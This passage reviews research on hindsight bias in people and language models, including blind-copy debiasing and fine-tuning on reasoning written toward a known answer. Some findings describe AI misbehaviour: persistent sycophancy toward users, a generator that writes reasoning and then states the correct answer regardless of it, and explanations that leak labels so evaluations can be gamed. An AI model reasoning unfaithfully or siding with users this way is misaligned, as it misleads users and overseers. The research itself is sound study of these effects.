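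The LessWrong post *Hindsight bias*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a later experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski that put the warning in a legal setting. People judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. The instructions defined the city as negligent if the foreseeable chance of flooding was above 10%. Of those who did not know whether a flood had happened, 76% thought the risk too small to require precautions, so at most 24% would have faulted the city. Of those who knew about the flood, 57% found the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood but was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

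People given a warning like this learn which error to avoid but not how to avoid it. Schwarz and colleagues (2007) argue that extra effort helps only people who already have a suitable strategy, and that others will put more effort into the wrong one. They note that making people accountable for their decisions improves performance in some cases and harms it in others.

Instructions sometimes help, however. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had people judge the probabilities of outcomes three times in each of two scenarios. When foresight instructions came after hindsight instructions, people lowered their estimates, even though they already knew the outcome. The lower estimates may not match what they would have said before learning the outcome, but the result suggests that part of the usual effect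 depends on how people interpret the question. Someone who has just learned how a story ended may assume that the experimenter wants an answer that takes the ending into account.

### Explaining how things could have gone differently

Explaining another outcome gives people a specific task. Slovic and Fischhoff tested this approach in 1977 with descriptions of scientific experiments. People who read the results were less surprised by them, and more confident that they would replicate, than people who considered the same results as a possibility. Asking people to explain how the study could have had the opposite result reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

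Arkes and colleagues tested a version of the "consider the opposite" strategy with clinicians in 1988. The clinicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true. According to Roese and Vohs, giving reasons reduced hindsight bias without eliminating it. They list similar results in accounting, policy analysis and legal judgement, and call the strategy consistently effective.

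They think it works by counteracting both knowledge updating and sense-making. It makes people search for facts that pointed to a different outcome. Thinking of other possible causes of the result, and other possible results of the same causes, also makes the first causal explanation seem less inevitable.

The exercise may instead work just by making people's answers more moderate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways this could happen. People who consider two opposing possibilities may settle on an answer between them, or they may feel less certain and choose a middle answer to express that.

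In the theatre example, the answer-blind forecast of a sell-out was 45%, and the forecast written with the result in view was 85%. If someone who knew the result thought about how the night might have failed to sell out and lowered their forecast to 50%, the bias would seem almost gone. But if the answer-blind forecast had been 75%, lowering theirs to 50% would have moved them further from it, from 10 percentage points too high to 25 too low. A smaller average bias therefore doesn't prove that people have recovered their earlier view. Experimenters would need to include cases where the original forecast was already high.

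According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Hirt and Markman found that considering any other outcome had similar benefits to considering the opposite of what happened. The review reports little evidence, however, that considering alternatives improves clinical reasoning. In one study, medical students who used a presentation format designed to bring out their reasoning considered more diagnoses and justified their decisions more fully, but the format's effect on diagnostic accuracy is still unknown.

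### When more alternatives backfire

Although considering two alternatives may reduce hindsight bias, listing many can increase it. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found the increase in 2002 when they asked people to list either a few or many ways in which an event could have turned out differently.

People who struggle to think of a tenth way the Gurkas could have beaten the British may conclude that a Gurka victory was never likely. They have more arguments against the known outcome than people who stopped at two, but they treat their difficulty in finding another as evidence. This is the same fluency effect that occurs with explanations for the known outcome, except that here the difficulty makes the alternatives seem less likely.

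Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives. A review board that applied the remedy too conscientiously, by demanding an exhaustive list of other possible outcomes after every accident, could end up more convinced that the accident was inevitable.

### Blinding people and keeping records

Blinding means hiding the outcome from the person making the judgement, so that they have no knowledge of it to discount. Medicine has long used it. In 1910, Massachusetts General Hospital introduced conferences in which a physician reasoned aloud through an unfamiliar case in front of colleagues. These conferences later became less common, partly because physicians felt pressure to reach the right diagnosis.

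*Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* (Waliany, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a revival of this method at Stanford's medical school. In ordinary case-based teaching, the instructor knows the diagnosis and can steer students toward it. In the Stanford course, only a facilitator knew the case and revealed information in the order the patient's doctors had received it, while a physician and students tried to interpret it. The course ran for 27 one-hour sessions between 2015 and 2018, with 170 students.

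It was fairly easy to find physicians willing to reason in public without knowing the answer. Twelve of the 15 the organizers invited agreed, and only one of the other three cited reluctance to be blinded.

The evidence that students benefited is weaker. Waliany and colleagues surveyed 29 participants and 35 other students about 14 skills before and after the 2016 course. Compared with non-participants in their year, first-year participants reported significantly greater improvement on three skills, and second-year participants on one. With 28 comparisons, chance alone would likely produce one or two such differences. The participants had chosen to take the course, all the students rated themselves, and the survey did not measure hindsight bias.

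The physician was blinded, but the organizer who compiled the case from medical records already knew the diagnosis. Hindsight could therefore still have influenced which details the physician heard, as it can in discharge summaries.

Blinding is practical when one person can withhold the outcome from another, as in teaching, second opinions and some reviews of past decisions. It is much harder in court, where jurors in a flood case can hardly avoid learning that there was a flood. An expert witness, however, could assess the information the city had beforehand without being told about the flood.

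A written record of an earlier judgement is useful when the same person will judge before and after learning the outcome, because they can look up their original forecast instead of reconstructing it. The record should be made early, because hindsight bias grows with time, and it should be dated. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese in which people repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome as events unfolded, then tried to recreate those estimates once they knew the ending. They remembered the pattern of their growing confidence quite well but placed each increase too early. Someone who relied on memory after an accident might correctly recall becoming worried, but wrongly recall being worried in time to prevent it.

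A useful record of a forecast lists the reasons as well as the probability, because Fischhoff's students could give nearly the right probability for a British victory and still misjudge which facts they would have considered important. Nobody can make such a record once the outcome is known, so this remedy is unavailable for events that no one thought to forecast.

### Telling models to set an outcome aside

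Jhang adapted Fischhoff's second experiment for language models. The 90 test items came from a public collection of short everyday situations, each with two possible results. For example, an item might say that someone dropped a glass on a stone floor, and offer "the glass broke" and "the glass bounced" as results. The results did not have to be mutually exclusive.

For each result, the model answered in separate sessions under four conditions:

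- In the foresight condition, it estimated the probability without learning what had happened.
- In the instructed condition, it learned the result, and the prompt told it to set this aside and predict from the situation alone.
- In the uninstructed condition, it learned the result and answered the same retrospective question, but without the instruction to set the result aside.
- In the confirmation condition, it learned the result and answered the original foresight question again.

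The table shows the average change from the foresight estimate, in percentage points, for the instructed and uninstructed conditions. The last column is the average probability in the confirmation condition. Jhang ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning.

| Model | Instructed | Uninstructed | Probability in the confirmation condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 | 100.0% |
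| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | −1.9 | +9.0 | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −4.0 | −3.1 | 75.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 | 94.0% |

When given the instruction, no model showed the increase of about 9 points that Fischhoff found in students who tried to disregard an outcome. Most averages fell slightly. In the first four rows, the shifts were smaller than 5 points, the smallest effect of interest Jhang had set in advance.

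Without the instruction, three models raised their estimates by 46 to 50 points. That would be a very large hindsight bias if they had understood the question as intended, but the last column suggests that they may not have. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 100% to results that the prompt said had happened, as if it had been asked what actually occurred. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave these results only about 75%, so they probably took the question to be about how likely such a result usually is. They were also the two whose estimates hardly changed without the instruction.

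If that is right, the instruction may have worked largely by clarifying which probability to give. This would resemble what Salmen and colleagues found in people. Jhang's data don't establish this explanation, and the very large shifts were not among the effects registered for formal testing.

Averages near zero also don't show that a model recovered its foresight estimates. If gpt-oss-120b raised one estimate by 20 points and lowered another by 20, the average change would be zero, although neither estimate would match its foresight value. To test whether the results still affected the estimates, one would need to compare the absolute change for each item with how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

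### Asking a model for several estimates

Jhang also tested whether models judge better when they give several estimates. In people, averaging two or more guesses from the same person can improve accuracy. The prompt asked for five probabilities and a weight for each, with the weights adding up to 1. In an example from another part of the study, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% as a direct answer. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is

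0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.925%.

This only loosely resembles considering the opposite, because the model doesn't have to explain how another result could have happened. It also writes all five numbers in one answer, so each can influence the next.

The effects on the hindsight test varied. With the instruction to set the result aside, the average change from foresight was as follows:

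| Model | One estimate | Five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −4.0 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | −2.0 |

Five estimates brought the average shift closer to zero for four of the six models, but gave gpt-oss-120b a 6-point shift in the direction of hindsight bias. The improvements came from raising estimates that had been too low, which is not what a remedy for hindsight bias should do.

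In the confirmation condition, the format made gpt-oss-120b less certain of results it had just learned. Its average probability fell by 10.7 points, the largest effect among the study's registered tests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose by 4.2 points. A fall is easy to explain for a model that starts near 100%, because it can't go higher and any spread among its five estimates lowers the average. A similar drift toward the middle could account for some of the apparent benefit people get from considering alternatives.

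A follow-up used probability problems with exact answers, so Jhang could measure errors directly. Four models, including Qwen3-8B, missed the correct probability by an average of 5.1 points when they answered directly and 10.5 points when they gave five weighted estimates. Asking them to work through the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.8 points. Applying the weights made almost no difference, since a plain average of the same five estimates was just as inaccurate. But asking for weights led the models to produce worse estimates, as the error was 7.8 points when they gave estimates without weights.

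Another kind of problem described the same rates as either successes or failures. Five weighted estimates were more accurate than a direct answer, but one model accounted for most of that gain, and working through the arithmetic was again better. When a model can calculate the answer, asking it to do so works better than asking for more guesses. Most questions about past events cannot be answered by calculation, so the hindsight test is more relevant to them.

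### Consulting a copy without the information

Christian and Mazor studied race, gender and the user's identity rather than outcomes. They measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave without the information, a difference that Jhang's averages don't show.

They varied the person's race and gender in 65 scenarios, each requiring a yes-or-no decision about that person, to produce 520 prompts. They also wrote a version of each scenario that mentioned neither race nor gender. They measured each answer by the difference in log-odds between "yes" and "no". On this scale, an increase of 1.34 raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 79%.

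The table shows the average distance between the model's decision and its own blind decision, which it made without information about race and gender.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
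| Say what you would have decided without knowing | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the model's decisions further from those it would have made without the information, and the most direct request for that blind decision moved them furthest. Yet several instructions reduced the average differences between demographic groups, and those differences were no longer statistically significant when the redacted version was in the same conversation. An instruction can therefore make a model look fairer on average while moving its individual decisions further from the blind ones.

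In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favoured male applicants by 0.67. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95.

Some of the distance may have come from the wording of the instructions, which often made the models more likely to say "yes" whoever the applicant was, rather than from a failure to ignore race and gender. Adding the same instructions to the versions without race and gender would show how much of the shift the wording alone caused.

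#### How the models used their copies

Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool that sent a prompt to a copy of itself in a fresh session. The models rarely used it unless told to disregard something. Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24% when told to ignore race and gender, but they almost never used it when told not to discriminate.

They also made mistakes in the prompts they wrote, sometimes leaving out the question as if the copy could see the original conversation. Qwen's prompts contained gendered pronouns in 78% of cases when the instruction was to ignore race and gender.

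To test the value of the copy's answer separately from these mistakes, the researchers gave the models a correctly redacted prompt and the copy's answer to it. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their decisions were then closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group. The copy's answer helped because the information could not have influenced it, so the models no longer had to imagine a blind answer.

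#### Disputes involving the user

The results were less complete for sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing about cleaning, and always showed the model both accounts in full. They changed only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side". Switching which side belonged to the user moved GPT-4.1's support by 9.34 on the log-odds scale. Telling the model not to be sycophantic again overshot, making it favour the other party by 5.94.

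The blind copies saw randomly chosen letters in place of "my" and "their". GPT-4.1 adopted its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so some sycophancy remained. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The data show that GPT-4.1 overrode verdicts selectively, but not that it did so deliberately. The user's identity was still in its context when it gave the final answer and could have influenced that answer as before. Using the copy's verdict directly would avoid this problem.

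### Blinding a model to an outcome

The same method should work for an outcome that appears only in the prompt, though Christian and Mazor did not test this. The developer could record the fresh copy's answer and use the outcome for other purposes.

The main risk is that a model that knows the outcome might leave out facts that don't fit it when writing the copy's prompt. Sending the copy the original material is safer than sending a rewritten version.

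Using the saved judgement instead of asking for a new one is also important. In the experiment by Almeida and colleagues, most of the models changed their probability ratings after learning how the story ended, even though their earlier estimates were still in the prompt. A person could make the same mistake by consulting a written forecast and then adjusting it.

Models and people respond differently to warnings. The instruction to avoid hindsight bias barely changed people's verdicts about the flood, while instructions to models often caused large changes, some of them in the wrong direction. Changing the instructions for writing lessons also helped some of Nakayashiki's models much more than others. There is no obvious reason to expect models to show the backfire that Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found, because it depends on how hard the task feels, and a model can usually produce ten alternatives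 as readily as two. Ten weak alternatives might still make the known outcome look stronger by comparison. This would be easy to test by varying the number that a model has to write.

Using a fresh copy of a model does not blind it to an outcome learned in training, because the copy has the same weights. The only remedy available within that model at the moment of judgement is then an instruction to forget, which worked only partly for Li and colleagues. Prompts that tell a model to hide its knowledge of an answer while writing training data have a similar weakness, but in that case a developer can usually remove the answer instead.

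When a model has learned an outcome in training, the closest substitute for a colleague who doesn't know the outcome is a model whose knowledge cutoff precedes it, although that model's abilities and background knowledge will differ. A forecast that the newer model made before it learned the outcome would be a better comparison, but none can exist if the event was already in its training data when developers first ran it.

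## Fine-tuning on explanations written toward a known answer

Developers show a generator the correct answer because a model that can't solve a problem unaided produces no correct reasoning to train on.

### STaR and the deleted hint

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced an influential version of this method. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, a set of questions and correct answers, and about ten examples of worked reasoning. Their algorithm repeats five steps:

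1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Reasoning that reaches the correct answer goes into the training set.
3. For each question the model got wrong, a new prompt reveals the correct answer, and the model writes its reasoning again.
4. If the new reasoning reaches the correct answer, it also goes into the training set, but the hint is deleted from the prompt stored with it.
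5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on this set and use the result in the next round.

The fourth step makes the reasoning look as if the model had found it without help. Zelikman and colleagues called the third step "rationalization" and did not mean it as a criticism. Without rationalization, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, and it stops improving once it can't solve any new ones.

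On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, accuracy was 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, perhaps because rationalization supplied reasoning for just 0.5% of the training questions. The benefit was clearer on addition problems, where the model learned to handle several number lengths at the same time rather than one after another.

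On CommonsenseQA, the version with rationalization trained on 86.7% of the available questions, and the version without it trained on 69.7%. The extra questions may explain the gain, so the result does not show that reasoning written toward a known answer is as useful for training as reasoning written without knowing the answer.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried an alternative, sampling more varied answers until one was correct. They found that this produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and that training on them made the model worse. Some of STaR's reasoning was also weak. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have the property named in the question, then asserted that the correct option had it without giving further reasons.

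### Explanations that give away the answer

Researchers had already found a related problem in explanations written by people. An explanation leaks the label if a reader can identify the answer from the explanation alone. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) used a language model as the reader and estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for commonsense questions, leaked the label. The estimate was about 97% for e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

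A good explanation should point to its conclusion, so leaking the answer isn't a fault in itself. Leakage becomes a problem when researchers judge explanations by how well they help a reader predict a model's answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) notes that a model could pass such a test by writing a period for every positive answer and a comma for every negative one.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* therefore measures the gain in the reader's accuracy separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then averages the two gains. If the gains are 30 and 4 percentage points, the score is 17, however many explanations are in each group. *Evaluating Explanations* argues that averaging may not solve the problem and instead gives the reader explanations only during training. Hiding the labels doesn't fully solve it either. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) replaced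 class names with codes such as "Class_0", but an explanation that linked the code to "surgeon" still revealed the class.

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) tested leakage with human readers. People saw an explanation and the answer options for 100 questions, but not the questions. They picked the correct answer in 43% of cases with CoS-E and 78% with ECQA, a more carefully written collection. One CoS-E explanation of where to find a cheap book was only "discount shop retail shop".

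ECQA's explanations always discussed the correct option first, and models learned to exploit this. Sun and colleagues trained a model with explanations in 5% of its prompts. It scored 93.9% when the test explanations kept their original order and 76.7% when their sentences were shuffled. A model trained with an explanation in every prompt scored 31.4% on questions without one, while a model trained without explanations scored 57.0%. This shows that a model can come to depend on information it will later lack, but it is not a test of STaR, because these models read explanations and did not learn to write them.

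### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, worked out which reasoning a model should ideally learn from when the data contain only questions and answers. They treat the reasoning as a hidden variable, something that leads to the answer but doesn't appear in the data. The probability of the correct answer is then a sum over every chain of thought the model might write:

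P(A|Q) = Σ P(R|Q) × P(A|Q, R)

Their method, TRICE, trains the model to increase the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the questions. If every chain ends in a definite answer, the last factor is 1 for chains that reach A and 0 for the rest. By Bayes' rule, the ideal training chains are then the ones the model would write from the question alone, excluding those that don't reach A and keeping the rest in the same relative proportions. A chain written with the answer in view may reach A even if the model would almost never write it unaided.

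This ideal suits mathematics better than forecasting. Even if the generator is not given the answer, a filter for correct answers discards sensible forecasts that turned out wrong, as in the theatre example.

TRICE stores one chain of thought for each question. The first one can come from a prompt that shows the answer. The current model then keeps trying the question without the answer, and each correct attempt replaces the stored chain. If the model solves a question once in 100 attempts, a chain written with the answer shown stays in place for about 100 attempts on average.

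Phan and colleagues also explain why STaR tends to neglect hard questions. It approximately maximizes P(A|Q) itself and not its logarithm, and the two gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the model) are related by

∇P(A|Q) = P(A|Q) × ∇log P(A|Q).

Compared with the logarithmic version, a question the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets one-fiftieth the weight of a question it solves half the time. By the end of training on GSM8K, STaR had correct reasoning for 80.2% of the training questions and a test accuracy of 53.5%, while TRICE had 98.8% and 74.7%. Training on the correct chains from several attempts made without seeing the answer gave a test accuracy of 77.9%, although TRICE beat that method on a second set of tasks.

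The researchers also tried training a separate generator that could see the answer. In one run, it learned to write almost the same reasoning as a model that couldn't see the answer, then give the correct answer regardless of where that reasoning led. The two models' distributions differed by only 0.61 nats (a unit for the difference between probability distributions) over the reasoning, but by 42.5 nats over the final-answer section. A filter that checked only the final answer would have accepted these outputs.

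### Training on the same problems with and without the answer

Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of writing toward a known answer. They had Qwen3-8B write chains of thought for the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They discarded chains with wrong final answers and kept the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced a correct chain. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the chains from each prompt, using the same settings.

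The table gives the accuracy of the two students, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Answer-blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025, olympiad problems | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 54.8% | 54.0% |

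Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. Training on the answer-blind chains barely changed its performance, but training on the answer-conditioned chains made it much worse. The loss grew with difficulty, from nothing on the easiest MATH-500 problems to about 27 percentage points on AIME. Every chain in both sets had a correct final answer, so the correctness filter could not separate the harmful chains from the others.

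The length of the training chains does not explain the gap. The answer-conditioned chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind chain to the length of its counterpart and trained another student, which scored 95.0% on MATH-500. During the test, the student trained on answer-conditioned chains wrote longer chains than the answer-blind student and failed to give an answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%.

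The researchers found similar damage in programming, where accuracy on one test fell from 68.3% to 58.8%. They also found it when models from two other families wrote the chains for Qwen3-8B. Among eight models that trained on their own chains, the accuracy loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. Training on answer-blind chains can also lower accuracy. One DeepSeek model fell from 77.8% to 65.8% after training on its own.

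Neither difference on the multiple-choice tests was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues say this is because such questions require little derivation. That is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level questions often require extended reasoning. Qwen3-8B also scored only 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond before fine-tuning, compared with 58.1% in Peng and colleagues' tests. If Lee and colleagues' setup did not draw out the model's full reasoning, it could have hidden some of the damage.

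### The early statement of the answer

Lee and colleagues looked for a visible sign of the problem. They define a corpus's answer-first rate as

number of chains that first state the correct answer in their opening 20% / number of chains.

The rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind chains and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. This difference partly carried over to the students' own MATH-500 chains, which they wrote without the answer in the prompt. The rate was 36.5% for the student trained on answer-blind chains and 48.7% for the one trained on answer-conditioned chains. On problems that both students and the original model solved, the rates were 35.8% and 45.2%. However, the second student's chains were longer, so their opening 20% contained more text. With an opening of fixed length, the gap on these problems shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

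Across the eight models, the increase in the answer-first rate correlated strongly with the loss in accuracy (r = 0.96). Before a model from a new family was trained, this relationship predicted that it would lose 17.4 points, and it lost 17.6. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer could use this measure to check a generator before training any students.

To find out whether the early-answer chains were responsible for the damage, the researchers divided the 935 answer-conditioned chains into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. Problems with early answers might simply be easier, so they also trained students on the answer-blind chains for the same two groups of problems. These are the MATH-500 results from one training run:

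| Problems, grouped by their answer-conditioned chain | Trained on answer-conditioned chains | Trained on answer-blind chains |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early | 64.2% | 94.0% |
| Answer stated later or never | 86.2% | 94.8% |

The difference-in-differences is

(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 21.2 percentage points.

The effect averaged 16.9 over three runs, somewhat less than in the first run. The chains that stated the answer later still did some harm, since the student trained on them scored 8.6 points below its answer-blind counterpart.

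Lee and colleagues then removed the first line that stated the answer in each of the 438 early-answer chains. This cut about 1.4% of the text in a typical chain, but the new student trained on the edited chains scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost.

They conclude that the early statement itself causes most of the harm, but 48.9% of the answer-blind chains for the same 438 problems also stated the answer early, and the student trained on those chains still scored 94.0%. An early answer may do little harm if the model worked it out quickly and then checked it. The removed lines were also typically about 300 characters long, so they contained more than a number, and some may have presented the answer as already known. Inserting only the answer into answer-blind chains would help distinguish these possibilities.

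### Three measures of dependence on the answer

The answer-first rate works when the answer is a short expression. Peng and colleagues studied open-ended requests to chatbots, where the answer A is a whole response that another model already wrote. They measured anchoring, or how much the reasoning depends on that answer, in three ways.

Lexical anchoring measures how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning:

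Lexical = Σ idf(w) × min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) × n_A(w)

The sums cover content words w that appear in the answer but not in the question. n_R(w) and n_A(w) are the number of times w occurs in the reasoning and in the answer, and idf(w) is a weight that is higher for rarer words. Suppose the answer contains three such words once each, with weights of 4, 3 and 3. If the reasoning uses only the first, the score is 4/10, or 40%.

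Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in next-token entropy, H, when the answer is visible:

Trajectory = (1/T) × Σ [H(next token | Q, earlier tokens) − H(next token | Q, A, earlier tokens)]

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning. Peng and colleagues measure the drop at only five points in each chain to save computation.

Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the reasoning reveals about the answer. Let ℓ(A|C) be the average base-2 logarithm of the probability of each answer token, given the context C. Then

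Probabilistic = [ℓ(A|Q, R) − ℓ(A|Q)] / [−ℓ(A|Q)],

with values below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. If the answer averages 2 bits of surprise per token after the question alone and 1.5 bits after the reasoning as well, the score is 25%. A positive score need not be a fault, because sound reasoning should make its conclusion easier to predict.

### Telling a model to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with two that told the model to conceal the answer. The first repeated three times that the explanation must not state or hint at anything in the solution. The second also forbade any sign of having "peeked" and threatened severe punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". A fourth prompt used the researchers' own skeleton method.

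The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on a scale where 0 is the average for answer-blind reasoning and 50 is the median of the four methods.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Requiring the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes. A person who tries not to think of a white bear has to keep checking for the thought, which keeps the bear in mind. Similarly, a model that must not reveal an answer may have to keep tracking it to avoid it.

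They present ironic monitoring as a hypothesis and have not tested it inside a model. It predicts, for example, that the model will pay more attention to the answer while writing under a suppression prompt. Trajectory anchoring could also rise for a simpler reason, even if the model is not monitoring itself. Reasoning that avoids naming the answer tends to be vague, and vague text may be easier to continue for a model that can see what it refers to.

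The increase is also not very robust. On Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the first suppression prompt and to 50.4 with the second. An earlier measure, based on how uncertainty varied along a chain, didn't show a reliable increase either. There is therefore better evidence that suppression failed to remove the dependence than that it made the dependence worse.

### Planning with a skeleton

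The skeleton method has the model outline its reasoning first, rather than telling it what to avoid. Each step in the outline has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description of the operation without its result. For example, a step might be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from this outline, and it can see the answer during both stages.

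This lowered all three anchoring scores. The share of chains with both trajectory and probabilistic scores below 50 rose from 38.0% with the neutral prompt to 54.8%. In a separate check, the reasoning still led toward the same kind of response in 98.9% of cases, so the scores did not fall because the model drifted off the subject.

The researchers then trained student models on 100,000 chains from each method. For a distilled version of the skeleton method, they first fine-tuned a generator to write in this format. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on open-ended requests (ArenaHard), long conversations (MultiChallenge), science and mathematics.

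| Training chains | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | not reported | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Distilled skeleton | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

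The skeleton method beat both suppression prompts on every test, and the distilled version did even better. Some of this advantage may come from the distilled version's generator, which had extra training on a stronger model's reasoning. In the published formulas, the distilled version's students also receive the answer as an input during training. Peng and colleagues do not explain how this fits their aim of preparing a model to reason without the answer.

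All the students did much worse on AIME than the untrained model. Peng and colleagues blame both the reasoning written with the answer known and the lack of competition mathematics in the training requests. They did not train a student on reasoning written without the answer for this comparison, so the size of each effect is unknown.

A smaller test, with 16,000 requests, did include answer-blind reasoning. On ArenaHard, training on one answer-blind attempt per request scored 45.2, and training on the best of three scored 46.7. The neutral prompt scored 44.0, the skeleton method 48.2 and its distilled version 55.1. In open-ended tasks, then, training on reasoning written with a good answer in view may work as well as training on answer-blind reasoning, or better, depending on how the generator uses that answer.

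### Why one instruction helped and another failed

Lee and colleagues also tested milder prompts that still showed the answer. One told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. The student that trained on those chains scored 90.7% on MATH-500, compared with 78.9% for the original prompt and 95.1% for answer-blind chains. The paper describes this as recovering about two-thirds of the loss, but its figures give

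(90.7 − 78.9) / (95.1 − 78.9) = 73%.

Two more neutral prompts did better, at 93.7% and 94.3%. This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that instructions to hide the answer don't work. They summarize their first suppression prompt as telling the model to reason step by step and not reveal the answer until the end, which sounds almost the same as the derive-first instruction.

The full prompts are quite different, however. Peng and colleagues' suppression prompts put the solution before the explanation and ban any information from the solution in the explanation, so the model has to explain an answer without mentioning its content. The derive-first instruction gives the model a task it can carry out, and the answer appears where a solver would normally reach it. In this respect it resembles the skeleton method more than suppression.

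The tasks also differ. A mathematics problem usually has one short answer, which the model can reach by reasoning that doesn't depend on having seen it. A chatbot's response to an open-ended request contains many choices of content and wording, and a model reasoning from scratch would rarely make all the same ones. It may be impossible to explain the response without revealing some of them.

The two papers also measure success differently. Lee and colleagues compare students' accuracy with that of an answer-blind student. Peng and colleagues use trajectory anchoring as the basis for their claim about increased dependence, but nobody has measured anchoring for derive-first chains. Suppression had mixed effects on students' scores, slightly improving the ArenaHard results and worsening the MultiChallenge results. Peng and colleagues' neutral prompt was also milder than Lee and colleagues' original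 one because it already included instructions to explore and reassess, so there was less for a better instruction to recover.

The findings are therefore compatible. An experiment that tested both instructions on the same mathematics problems and measured both trajectory anchoring and student accuracy would show whether the wording or the task matters more.

### When a problem is too hard to solve unaided

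Lee and colleagues recommend answer-blind generation, but their main experiment includes only problems the model could solve without seeing the answer. STaR reveals the answer only for problems the model has failed. With answer-blind generation, the model would have to try those problems again, or researchers would have to leave them out.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 16 attempts will produce a correct chain only about 15% of the time, and 100 attempts about 63% of the time. If the model can't solve the problem at all, more attempts won't help. Some successes will be lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions. A training set built this way contains more easy problems and fewer of the ones the model could learn most from.

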